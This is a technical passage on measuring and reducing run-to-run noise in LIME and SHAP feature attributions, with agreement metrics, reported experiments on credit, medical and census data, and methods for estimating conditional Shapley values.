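To measure sampling noise, researchers run the explainer several times with the same model, input and perturbation scheme but different random draws, then compare the results. The outcome depends on how they measure agreement, because two runs can look almost identical on one measure and have nothing in common on another.

### Measures of agreement

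Suppose two runs give four features the attributions (0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.28, 0.29, 0.30). No attribution has moved by more than 0.03, but the order has reversed. The Euclidean distance between the runs is the square root of the summed squared differences:

$$\sqrt{0.03^2+0.01^2+0.01^2+0.03^2}\approx0.045.$$

Top-*k* Jaccard distance depends only on which *k* features have the largest attributions, ignoring sign. It equals one minus the ratio of the number of features in both top-*k* sets to the number in at least one. The top-two sets here have no feature in common, so their distance is 1, the maximum. An applicant who asked for the two main reasons behind a refusal would get entirely different reasons from the two runs.

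Jaccard distance ignores the order within a set. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes it into account by comparing the top feature, then the top two, and so on down the list, with more weight on the early comparisons. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, calculate it as

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^dA_d,\qquad p=1-\frac1d,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $A_\ell$ is the share of the top $\ell$ features that the two lists have in common. In the example these shares are 0, 0, 2/3 and 1, so RBO is about 0.52. Even a complete reversal gets a middling score, because both full lists contain the same features.

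Spearman correlation compares the two sets of ranks and runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. For more than two runs, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which applies LIME to images of documents, averages the correlation over all pairs of runs. Kendall's W, which image researchers also use to compare different fills, handles all $m$ runs at once. It adds up the ranks that each feature $i$ received to get $R_i$ and measures how far these sums lie from their mean $\bar R$:

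$$W=\frac{12\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(d^3-d)}.$$

If there are no ties, the average Spearman correlation equals $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, so the two contain the same information on different scales.

| Measure | Value for identical runs | Value for the two runs above |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0 | 0.045 |
| Top-two Jaccard distance | 0 | 1 |
| Top-three Jaccard distance | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 − RBO | 0 | 0.48 |
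| Spearman correlation | 1 | −1 |
| Kendall's W | 1 | 0 |

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, designed two measures of how consistent LIME's explanations are across repeated runs. LIME usually selects a few features and then fits their weights. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) is the share of run pairs whose 95 percent confidence intervals for a feature's weight overlap, averaged over the features. Both indices run from 0 to 100.

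Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a loan default model trained on data from several Italian lenders. They ran LIME ten times to explain the model's prediction for one good payer, using seven features each time. With well-chosen settings, the runs agreed, and the most important features were the credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments. With a poorly chosen kernel width and penalty, every run produced a different surrogate. Calculating the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

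The CSI can be high even when the coefficients vary too much between runs to rank the features. A small sample scatters the coefficients, but it also widens their confidence intervals. If the intervals describe the noise accurately, those of two independent runs overlap about 99 percent of the time, however few samples each run uses.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run the explainer many times and estimate a distribution of attributions for each feature. They measure how separable two features' distributions $p$ and $q$ are by

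$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)},$$

which is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. An explanation is *k*-stable if *k* is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold, which Conti and colleagues set at 0.9. For two normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold of 0.9 requires their means to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. A single run would then put the two features in the wrong order about 3 percent of the time, assuming that their noise is independent.

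Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, start from a simpler measure, the share of runs that select the same features as the average of all runs. They convert this share to odds and compare it with prior odds that give each feature an even chance of being relevant. For three selected features, the prior probability is 1/8, or odds of 1 to 7. If 45 of 50 runs select those three, the odds are 9 to 1, which is 63 times the prior odds.

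### Repeated runs of LIME

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained one prediction of a random forest that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times, with 1,000 perturbations per run, and kept five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. In a set of twenty runs, the top two features were always the same, as were the top three, but the order of the top two varied, so two runs had the same top feature only 61 percent of the time.

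They found much more noise with a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time, which LIME treats as 600 features. For two patients, the average Jaccard similarity (one minus the Jaccard distance) between the top features of repeated explanations was 0.17 to 0.37, for sets of one to five features.

The noise depends on the model being explained as well as the number of samples. In *DLIME*, Zafar and Khan (2019) ran LIME ten times with 5,000 perturbations on one patient from each of three medical datasets. The average Jaccard distance between runs was 9 to 18 percent for a random forest and 39 to 58 percent for a small neural network. One patient per dataset is too few for precise figures, but the gap was large in all three datasets.

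Gruber saw a similar dependence on the model in data on Boston house prices. Over 100 runs, LIME's weights varied far more for a decision tree than for a linear regression. When a straight line fits the model imperfectly, the best-fitting line changes with each new set of perturbations. A line fits a linear model closely, so the weights vary less. Weights for an extreme record also varied more than weights for an average one, probably because fewer perturbations fell near it. Adding features to the model had no clear effect.

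In direct comparisons, LIME explanations have usually varied more between repeats than SHAP explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* repeated both methods on a random forest's income predictions for 120 people from US census data. The median Spearman correlation between repeats was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for SHAP. But LIME evaluated 5,000 perturbations per explanation, while SHAP combined each of 1,500 coalitions with 40 background records, for a total of 60,000 altered inputs. Some of SHAP's advantage may come from using more altered inputs.

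### Repeated runs of SHAP

SHAP can look almost free of noise if the background stays the same. Conti and colleagues took 50 records from each of four datasets for their separability experiments and explained each record 50 times. On two of the datasets, SHAP's attributions were nearly identical in every run. For a random forest on a heart disease dataset, SHAP was at least as *k*-stable as LIME for 74 percent of the records, and LIME was at least as *k*-stable as SHAP for 36 percent.

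Hwang and colleagues drew new background records for each run and found much more disagreement. Their scheme draws 100 records at random from the training data, so the choice of records counts as sampling noise. They used separate random seeds for training the model and running the explainer, which let them vary one while holding the other fixed. For each kind of variation, five runs gave ten pairs to compare per person.

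The experiment used four datasets. German Credit (988 records) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000) concern credit risk, Diabetes (392) concerns the onset of the disease, and ACS Income (45,960) concerns whether people in Virginia earn more than $50,000. Hwang and colleagues trained five kinds of model, from single decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

To judge whether a distance was large, they compared it with the distance between randomly generated explanations. For Euclidean distance, they split a total attribution $T$ at random among the features, using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. The expected squared distance between two such splits, $X$ and $Y$, is

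$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2=2T^2\cdot\frac{1-(m_1^2+\dots+m_d^2)}{1+\kappa}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the average share of the total that goes to feature $i$, and a higher $\kappa$ makes the splits more alike. The experiments used $T=0.4$ and values of $\kappa$ from 5 to 15. A leading group of one third of the features (rounded down) got 60, 70 or 80 percent of the total on average. Average shares were equal within this group and among the remaining features. The threshold was the square root of the lowest result.

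For rankings, they used the Mallows model, which shuffles a common ranking. The more pairs of features a shuffled ranking puts out of order, the less likely the model is to produce it. They again used the lowest average distance over several settings as the threshold.

The share of pairs above the threshold rounded to zero for every dataset and model when measured by Euclidean distance. The share measured by top-three Jaccard distance reached 24 percent on ACS Income, 28 percent on German Credit, 30 percent on Diabetes and 49 percent on Give Me Some Credit, all with the FT-Transformer.

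Part of this contrast comes from the thresholds. For the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives a Euclidean threshold of about 0.125, nearly three times the distance in the four-feature example, so the Euclidean test allows sizable changes. The Jaccard threshold is below 0.5, the smallest possible distance between two different top-three sets, so replacing even one of the three features puts the distance above the threshold.

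The figures for the leading feature don't depend on a threshold. On Give Me Some Credit with the FT-Transformer, the leading feature differed in 42.9 percent of run pairs. For 67.7 percent of the 9,000 borrowers in the test set, the five runs did not all have the same leading feature. The feature with the largest average attribution over the five runs came first in only 70.2 percent of individual runs. With the same model on German Credit and Diabetes, the equivalent figure was about 96 to 97 percent.

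Because of these differences between datasets, no single figure can describe how noisy SHAP is. Hwang and colleagues suggest that rankings change easily when several attributions are small and close together, but they did not test this directly.

The explainer seed controlled the background records but not all of KernelSHAP's sampling of coalitions, so Hwang and colleagues do not attribute all the variation to the background. Coalition sampling could contribute most on German Credit, whose 16 features form 65,536 coalitions, far more than the budget of 1,024. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, which form exactly 1,024 coalitions, so KernelSHAP could evaluate all of them. The 42.9 percent should therefore come almost entirely from the choice of background records.

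An explanation can vary between runs even when the prediction is confident. The FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk, but no two of the five runs had the same top three features. The size of the requested loan ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and the number of existing credits from second to eleventh. This applicant is an extreme case, with no feature in the top three in at least four runs, while the median applicant had three.

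Retraining the model with a new seed can also change the explanation. On the two small datasets, retraining generally caused more disagreement than redrawing the background, and on the two large ones it caused less. Retraining changes the function being explained, so a larger background cannot remove that disagreement.

Some noise also remains with the conditional fill. Hwang and colleagues estimated conditional Shapley values on Diabetes with 1,000 random draws per estimate. With the FT-Transformer, the leading feature differed in 5.2 percent of run pairs, compared with 7.1 percent for the independent fill with 100 background records. The two estimators had different budgets, so the gap doesn't show that conditioning itself reduces noise.

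### Taking more samples

Under the independent fill, a Shapley value is an average over background records, so its noise falls with the square root of their number. Suppose that two features' attributions would differ by $\Delta$ with unlimited records, and that this difference varies between individual records with standard deviation $s$. A run that draws $K$ records at random and evaluates every coalition then puts the two features in the wrong order with a probability of about

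$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt K}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the invented values $\Delta=0.005$ and $s=0.05$, the probability is 16 percent for 100 records, 2 percent for 400 and less than 0.01 percent for 1,600. Two runs with 100 records would disagree about the order 27 percent of the time, even though the noise in the difference is only about 0.005. Small movements like this barely register in Euclidean distance. If $\Delta$ is zero, the order is a coin toss however many records the run uses, and the accurate conclusion is that the features are tied.

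The experiments of Hwang and colleagues agree with this calculation in direction. On Give Me Some Credit with the FT-Transformer, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 records lowered the share of pairs with different top-three sets from 49 to 19 percent. On Diabetes, using all 313 training records lowered the share to zero after rounding. On German Credit, 9 to 13 percent of pairs still differed for the two neural networks with the full training set as background. Since no background records were left to redraw, the remaining noise probably came from the coalitions.

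The number of model queries grows in proportion to the number of records. Explaining the 9,000 borrowers once with 100 records took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. A user who has already made several runs can average them. If each run evaluates every coalition, averaging five runs with 100 records each gives the same explanation as one run with all 500.

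Gruber found that the spread of LIME's weights across repeated runs fell steadily as the number of samples rose, in data on both house prices and bicycle rentals. Sorting values into bins, the default in the R package, gave noisier weights than the other ways of sampling numerical columns. Drawing the perturbations more efficiently, as *GLIME* does, reduces the noise without a larger sample.

### Deciding when to stop

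A fixed number of samples can be wasteful for one prediction and too small for another. Zhou and colleagues let LIME choose the number with a statistical test. LIME often selects its features one at a time, each time adding the feature most strongly correlated with whatever the surrogate has not yet explained. Before S-LIME accepts a feature, it tests whether the lead over the runner-up would probably survive a new draw of perturbations. With estimated correlations $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ and $n$ samples, the lead must satisfy

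$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2> Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat v}{n}},$$

where $\hat v/n$ is the estimated variance of the lead. $Z_\alpha$ sets how strict the test is and equals about 1.64 for a 5 percent error rate. The factor of 2 is there because both the current run and its imagined repetition contain noise. If the lead is too small, S-LIME calculates how many samples would make it large enough and starts again. A lead half as large as required calls for four times as many samples.

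On the breast tumour model, S-LIME with a limit of 10,000 samples selected the same first four features in all twenty runs. The average Jaccard similarity for the top five features was 0.85, up from 0.59 with ordinary LIME. For the two sepsis patients, similarity rose to between 0.78 and 1, but ordinary LIME had 1,000 samples in that test and S-LIME could use up to 100,000. The comparison shows that S-LIME finds a sufficient number of samples, but it does not show that S-LIME is more stable than LIME with an equally large sample.

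Without the limit, two equally important features would keep the program running indefinitely. When S-LIME reaches the limit, it makes one last selection without testing. A user should then be told that the order is unresolved, since the list of features looks the same as one that passed every test.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) instead attaches an interval to each attribution. BayesLIME treats the difference between the surrogate and the model as random error that is smaller near the input. It then calculates a range that should contain the coefficient with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. BayesSHAP does the same with KernelSHAP's weights. The centre of the interval is the estimate that the original method would give with the same weights, so the interval shows the noise but doesn't reduce it.

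For one defendant in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the features' importance intervals overlapped so much with 100 perturbations that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 perturbations, the defendant's sex was clearly the most important feature.

The intervals also give an estimate of how many more perturbations a user needs:

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2}-S.$$

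$S$ is the number of perturbations already drawn, $s^2$ is the surrogate's weighted average squared error, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight of a perturbation, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. $W$ is the desired precision, measured from the centre of the interval to one end. The 4 appears because each feature is present in half of the perturbations, which gives its on-off value a variance of 1/4. With invented values of $S=200$, $s^2=0.01$ and $\bar\pi=0.5$, a precision of 0.02 requires about 570 more perturbations, and a precision of 0.01 requires about 2,900 more.

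As the number of perturbations grows, the interval around each coefficient shrinks to zero width, but the error term converges to the surrogate's bias. A user can therefore have a very precise coefficient for a line that fits the model badly. The surrogate's errors come from the shape of the model, but BayesLIME and the CSI both assume that they behave like random noise whose variance depends on the kernel weight, so the intervals are worth checking against a few repeated runs.

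### Remedies that change the target

Zafar and Khan's DLIME is a version of LIME with no random step. It clusters the training records, finds the record closest to the patient, and fits a linear surrogate to all the records in the same cluster. The average distance between its ten runs was therefore zero on every dataset.

That zero follows from DLIME's design, so it is not evidence that the explanations are good. Zafar and Khan used two clusters for each dataset, so the surrogate for any patient relied on one of only two sets of records. Of the 80 usable patients in the hepatitis dataset, they used 64 for training and the rest for evaluation. Visani and colleagues warn that this approach may approximate the model badly where training records are scarce. Zafar and Khan note that DLIME and LIME can give different explanations. DLIME eliminates the noise but estimates a different quantity from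 LIME.

*OptiLIME* (2020), a follow-up to the stability indices, looks for the most stable explanation that still describes the model locally. It measures stability with the VSI and CSI, and the surrogate's fit with $R^2$, the share of variation that the surrogate accounts for. Zhou and colleagues point out that the method chooses a kernel width and does not reduce the noise at any given width, so any gain in stability comes with a change in what is being estimated.

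The background sample for SHAP can be improved without changing the quantity SHAP estimates. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) introduced compress then explain, a method that selects a small set of records that usually resembles the full data more closely than a random sample does. It aims to match the accuracy of a larger random sample with fewer model queries. When Hwang and colleagues applied it to Give Me Some Credit with the FT-Transformer, the leading feature differed in 32.0 percent of run pairs, down from 42.9 percent with random sampling. On the two smaller datasets, the rate rose slightly, from 4.4 to 4.9 percent on German Credit and from 5.9 to 7.3 percent on Diabetes. The method helped on Give Me Some Credit, but the results with 1,600 random records suggest that much more of the disagreement there might be avoidable.

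### The k-means background

K-means sorts records into groups, each around a centre. SHAP users can replace a large background with these centres, each weighted by the size of its group. The version that Hwang and colleagues tested rounds every value in a centre to the nearest value observed for that feature, but the combination of values may not belong to any real person.

Runs with k-means backgrounds agreed with one another much more closely than runs with random backgrounds. Hwang and colleagues also compared both with a reference that used the full training set as background. On Give Me Some Credit, k-means explanations were farther from the reference, with an average Euclidean distance of 0.026 to 0.051, depending on the model, compared with 0.006 to 0.010 for random records. With a decision tree, the top-three features differed from the reference in 89 percent of comparisons for k-means,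 16 percent for compress then explain and 6 percent for random records.

The decision tree provides the cleanest evidence because its sampled and reference explanations added up to the same model output. For some neural networks they did not, so the background may not account for all of the distance between the two explanations.

K-means changes the explanation because it replaces a varied population with a few central cases. A model with curves or jumps can give different outputs for those cases than for the people they summarize, as in the earlier example of $f(x)=x^2$. Repeating the run does not correct this, because every run compares the borrower with nearly the same centres. Random backgrounds produce errors in different directions, so averaging more runs brings the result closer to the reference.

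This shows that a stable explanation can be incorrect. A user who judged the backgrounds only by how well their runs agreed would choose k-means, which was the furthest from the full-data result. Conti and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, noting that an explainer can achieve perfect *k*-stability if its attributions converge to arbitrary but distinct numbers, even though these give no information about the model.

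The full-data reference is correct only for a user who wants to compare a borrower with everyone in the training data rather than, for example, with applicants who narrowly passed. Repeating either explanation measures its noise but gives no evidence about which comparison suits the applicant's question.

Repeated runs provide a baseline for experiments that change the perturbation scheme. In the census experiment of *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeating the explanation moved age's share of the total attribution by a median of 0.44 percentage points for LIME and 0.09 for SHAP. If a new scheme moves the share by less than these amounts, a user who compares one run of each scheme cannot tell the effect from noise. Researchers can detect smaller effects by using the same random draws under both schemes, because much of the noise then cancels.

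## Controlled comparisons on tabular data

A controlled comparison keeps the model and the input fixed and changes only the perturbation scheme. In experiments on census, medical and other tabular data, the effect on the explanation depended heavily on which part of the scheme changed.

### Six samplers for the same prediction

Burger trained random forests on the Adult dataset of US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The forests used six features: age, weekly working hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and role in the household. Burger split the data in ten different ways and explained the predictions for 25 people from each split, 250 in total. For each prediction, LIME's software fitted a weighted linear surrogate to 1,500 perturbations, with its default binning switched off, and Burger varied only the source of the perturbations.

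Five of the six samplers started from the 150 training records most similar to the person. The joint reference drew complete records from this pool, so every combination of values belonged to a real person. The joint redraw repeated this with a new random draw to measure sampling noise. Three more samplers took the reference sample and shuffled its numerical columns, its categorical columns or all six columns. Shuffling keeps the values in each column but moves them to different records, which breaks the links between features. The last sampler, LIME's own, draws numbers from a normal distribution and categories according to their frequency in the whole training set.

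Burger compared each surrogate with the forest on the 50 most similar held-out records, and also at the person's own record.

| Sampler | Top feature differs from reference | Distance from reference coefficients | Squared error on held-out neighbours | Absolute error at the person's record | Perturbations flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reference | 0% | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.043 | 4.2% |
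| Joint redraw | 8.0% | 0.019 | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 4.2% |
| Numerical shuffle | 16.4% | 0.052 | 0.0064 | 0.034 | 4.4% |
| Categorical shuffle | 17.6% | 0.048 | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 4.8% |
| All-feature shuffle | 20.4% | 0.060 | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.247 | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 35.9% |

Redrawing alone changed the top feature in 8.0 percent of cases, so shuffling added roughly 8 to 12 percentage points beyond this noise. Held-out error was nearly the same for the first five samplers. When a model is curved or its features interact, several linear surrogates can fit a small neighbourhood about equally well, so fidelity scores can't be used to choose between their coefficients.

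LIME's own sampler changed the top feature in 90.0 percent of cases and nearly tripled the held-out error. The error rose in all ten splits, but the splits reuse one dataset, so they are not independent confirmations. Burger cautions that this sampler differs from the others in several ways at once, including how widely it samples, which population it represents and whether it preserves the links between features. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate a cause. Breaking the links within the neighbourhood by shuffling changed the top feature in at most 20.4 percent of cases, which suggests that broken links alone don't explain the result. Links could still matter more across the whole population, where the features vary more widely.

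The test records also favour the five local samplers, because Burger scored every surrogate on real records close to the person. Those records suit an explanation of how the model treats similar people, but someone interested in hypothetical changes might need different test inputs.

### Rare and impossible inputs

The last column of the table comes from a detector that measures how far a perturbation lies from its 15 nearest neighbours in a separate set of real records. Burger set the threshold so that about 10 percent of real records would exceed it. Of the perturbations from LIME's sampler, 35.9 percent exceeded it, but these may be rare records, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate, rather than impossible ones, such as a person who works 200 hours in a 168-hour week.

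Noise that preserves the correlation between features produces fewer rare inputs when that correlation is strong. Burger tested this on two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.95, using noise with half the spread of the data. Independent noise put 38.3 percent of perturbations in a low-density region that contains about 10 percent of real cases, while noise with the same correlation as the data put 1.2 percent there. In a breast tumour dataset, where the mean radius and perimeter of cell nuclei have a correlation of about 0.998, independent noise produced unusual pairs 66.4 percent of the time, compared with 11.7 percent for correlated noise. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of 0.31, the rates were almost equal, at 7.5 and 7.3 percent.

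Correlated noise can still produce impossible inputs. Burger measures these by the share of perturbations that break a stated constraint, called probability leakage:

$$L(Q;\mathcal{C})=Q(X\notin\mathcal{C}),$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of the perturbations and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of inputs that satisfy the constraints. The test perturbed 250 census records on five numerical features, including capital gain and capital loss, neither of which can be negative. Independent normal noise broke a physical constraint in 72.9 percent of perturbations, and noise that preserved the correlations did so in 73.2 percent. Resampling complete records from the 150 nearest neighbours never broke one.

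Two fields account for nearly all of this. When a person has no capital gain and no capital loss, both fields are zero, and noise centred on zero makes each of them negative half the time. With independent noise,

$$P(\text{at least one is negative})=1-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=0.75.$$

The width of the noise does not appear in this calculation, so smaller perturbations would break the constraint just as often. If the noise in the two fields has correlation $\rho$, the probability becomes

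$$\frac34-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi},$$

which is still 50 percent when the correlation is perfect. The observed rates are slightly below 75 percent because some people have a positive gain or loss, which leaves room for the noise.

In the six-sampler experiment, LIME's own sampler broke physical constraints in only 0.2 percent of perturbations, because the six features did not include capital gain or loss. The low figure is therefore weak evidence about LIME in general. The sampler produced a fractional age or number of hours in 99.9 percent of perturbations, but that is probably harmless for a forest, which only compares values with thresholds.

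Similar problems affect newer samplers. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes GMM-LIME, which clusters the training data and draws perturbations from a normal distribution fitted to one cluster. This follows the data more closely than fitting one normal distribution to all of it, but a normal distribution has no lower limit, so a cluster that includes small gains can still generate negative gains.

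Other constraints link one field to another. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a loan model that uses age and life stage, where age fully determines life stage. SHAP fills in features independently, so it can combine an age of 35 with the life stage "older". For one rejected applicant aged 35, SHAP ranked life stage as the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.23. When Lee and colleagues allowed only combinations that obeyed the rule, life stage received an attribution of zero and age ranked first. They computed both explanations exactly, so the difference was not due to sampling noise.

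Lee and colleagues then built a model for which they knew in advance that age should rank first. It predicts 1 for anyone over 50 and 0 for everyone else, plus an extra amount that applies only when life stage contradicts age, which never happens in real records. The independent fill broke the rule that life stage must match age in 31.8 percent of coalitions, compared with 4.8 percent for an estimated conditional fill and 5.1 percent for a method that keeps perturbations close to the observed data. As they increased the extra amount, SHAP ranked life stage first more often, although the share of impossible inputs stayed the same. The conditional fill and the method based on observed data ranked life stage first less often, but still did so for many people. When the rule was enforced, age always ranked first.

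With only two features, enforcing the rule is the same as using the exact conditional fill, so the conditional method's failures in this test occur because it estimates the distribution inaccurately. Supporters of the independent fill dispute the test's assumption that the model's behaviour on impossible records should not count.

The problem is common outside this artificial case. Across several real and synthetic datasets, Lee and colleagues found that standard SHAP estimators broke at least one dependency in roughly 64 to 74 percent of coalitions on average. Their software can discover dependencies from the data, but a coincidence in a small dataset may look like a dependency, so they advise users to check the ones it finds. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* mentions a further risk, that unrealistic perturbations can hide a model's bias from an explainer.

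### Where fidelity is scored

Burger measured how poorly a surrogate with high average fidelity can match a neural network near the input. The network separates two interlocking crescents of points. For each of 50 points near the class boundary, Burger drew 3,000 perturbations with normal noise, fitted a logistic surrogate and tested it on 4,500 new perturbations from the same distribution.

| Distance from the explained point | Share of test perturbations | Squared error | Target-Model Skill |
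|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall error is an average of the regional errors, weighted by the share of perturbations in each region:

$$0.043\times0.109+0.174\times0.084+0.783\times0.044\approx0.054.$$

The region nearest the explained point had the largest error but contributed less than a tenth of the total. At the explained points, where the network's output was close to 0.5, the surrogate was off by 0.19 on average. Burger repeated the fit using the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions, and the error near the point stayed at 0.109.

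More features would make the imbalance worse. In two dimensions, standard normal noise lands within 0.3 of its centre about 4.4 percent of the time. In six dimensions, this happens about 15 times in a million, so a score averaged over all the perturbations would contain almost no information about the area close to the input.

Target-Model Skill puts the error in context by comparing the surrogate with a simpler reference predictor:

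$$\text{TMS}_\mu(g;r)=1-\frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}.$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the surrogate, $r$ is the reference, and $D_\mu$ is the average squared difference over the evaluation distribution $\mu$. A score of 1 means the surrogate matches the model exactly, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative score means it does worse. Burger's reference was a constant, the network's average output over the perturbations used for fitting. Near the explained points, the surrogate scored 0.26, so it was only modestly better than that constant.

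The score depends on both the reference and the evaluation distribution, so a skill of 0.74 means little to a user who doesn't know them. Burger also chose points on the boundary between classes, where the network's output changes quickly, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

### Binned features

Analysts often replace exact values with ranges, for example by recording age in decades. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* measured how this affects SHAP and LIME explanations of a fixed model. Its random forest, trained on the Adult data, received each person's age rounded to the midpoint of a bin. The experiment used three, five or ten bins, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. With three bins of equal width, everyone younger than about 41 was assigned an age of 29.2.

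The experiment measured the effect of binning against a noise floor, the median change in the attribution for age when the explainer ran again on unchanged data. The table gives the effect as a multiple of that floor.

| Bins for age | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 |
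| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 |

SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than the noise floor under every binning, while LIME's did only with three bins. Binning may still have affected LIME where the value is below 1, because the binned and original explanations used the same random draws, whereas the noise floor came from different draws.

For SHAP, binning has two effects that this design cannot separate. Let $q$ be the rule that rounds age, $x$ the person's record and $B$ the background data. Then

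$$\text{SHAP}(f\circ q,\;x,\;B)=\text{SHAP}(f,\;q(x),\;q(B)).$$

Each SHAP perturbation takes its age either from the person or from a background record, so rounding the age after mixing the records gives the same result as rounding it before. Binning age is therefore equivalent to explaining the original model using rounded ages for both the person and the background data, so part of the change in the attribution reflects a real change in the input.

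No such identity holds for LIME, which draws exact ages and fits a straight line to a function that now changes in steps. The line may average out the steps, which would make LIME look more robust than it is. SHAP must also divide any change in the model's output among the features, while the intercept of LIME's surrogate can absorb it. The experiment can't show how much each effect contributes to the gap between the two methods.

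The predictions changed much less than the attributions. Binning altered the predicted class for at most 5.8 percent of the 120 people. But for 45 to 94 percent of them, depending on the bins, the predicted class stayed the same while SHAP's attribution for age changed more than it would in 95 percent of repeated runs. LIME's local $R^2$, the fit statistic that its software reports by default, had a median between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout, so checking it would not have revealed the changes in attributions either.

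Binning barely changed the order of the features. The median Spearman correlation between the original and binned rankings was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the top three features usually stayed the same. Binning therefore makes little difference to a shortlist of important features, but it could noticeably change the importance score of a single feature, such as age.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found much larger changes in rank, with age moving by as many as 20 places. For one person in a census dataset, age fell from first to fifth when they sorted it into 12 bins, even though the model and the explainer stayed the same. The two sets of results are compatible, because a median can stay the same while individual rankings change a lot. Hwang, Bell and colleagues also split each categorical feature into several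 columns, which makes the ranking longer. A shift of 20 places would be impossible among the 12 features of the later experiment. Some of their tests retrained the model on the binned data, which changes the function being explained.

### Estimating the conditional fill

*shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, offers the two main ways to estimate the conditional fill. Monte Carlo methods estimate the distribution of the absent features, draw values from it and average the model's outputs. Regression methods train a second model to predict the first model's output from the present features alone, so they need no perturbations.

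*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* tested both approaches on simulated data with eight normally distributed features. Because the distribution was known, the true conditional Shapley values were too. Methods that assumed a normal distribution, which was correct here, were usually the most accurate when the features were correlated. They did worse when the data were skewed and heavy-tailed. Regression improved as the correlations strengthened, and it often worked best when the second model had a similar form to the one being explained. The independent fill was accurate for uncorrelated features but often the least accurate when correlations were high.

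With real data the true values are unknown, so the comparison scores each method by

$$\text{MSE}_v=\text{average of }\bigl(f(x)-\hat v(S,x)\bigr)^2$$

over the test records and coalitions, where $\hat v(S,x)$ is the estimated average output when only the features in $S$ are present. The score is useful because of the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v-\hat v)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-\hat v)^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-v)^2\bigr],$$

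where $v$ is the true conditional average. The last term is the same for every method, so the method with the lowest score is also closest to the truth. But the term is unknown, so the score can rank methods without showing how close any of them comes. It also measures errors in the averages, which may partly cancel in the Shapley values.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) repeated the comparison with TabPFN. This neural network was trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. The table shows the best score for TabPFN and for the earlier methods.

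| Dataset | Independent fill | Best earlier method | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (continuous features) | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Diabetes | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Red wine | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

The independent fill had by far its worst result on the abalone data, where the features have an average correlation of 0.89. On the diabetes data, a plain linear regression that ran in under two seconds scored 0.126, almost equal to the best result, so a more elaborate estimator is not always worth the extra running time.

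TabPFN performed best on the abalone and diabetes data, where the models being explained were smooth. On the Adult and wine data, the models were built from decision trees, and tree-based regression methods did better than TabPFN. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only slightly worse on these two datasets, which is fair for Adult, but its score on the wine data is closer to that of the independent fill than to that of the best method.

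In practice, computing time may determine the choice of method. On the Adult data, the best method took 35 days of processor time. TabPFN took just under three days on a graphics processor, or about 11 hours with a faster setting that scored almost as well. In the earlier simulations, a Monte Carlo method took about nine seconds per explanation, while one of the regression methods explained 250 predictions in half a second after less than two minutes of training.

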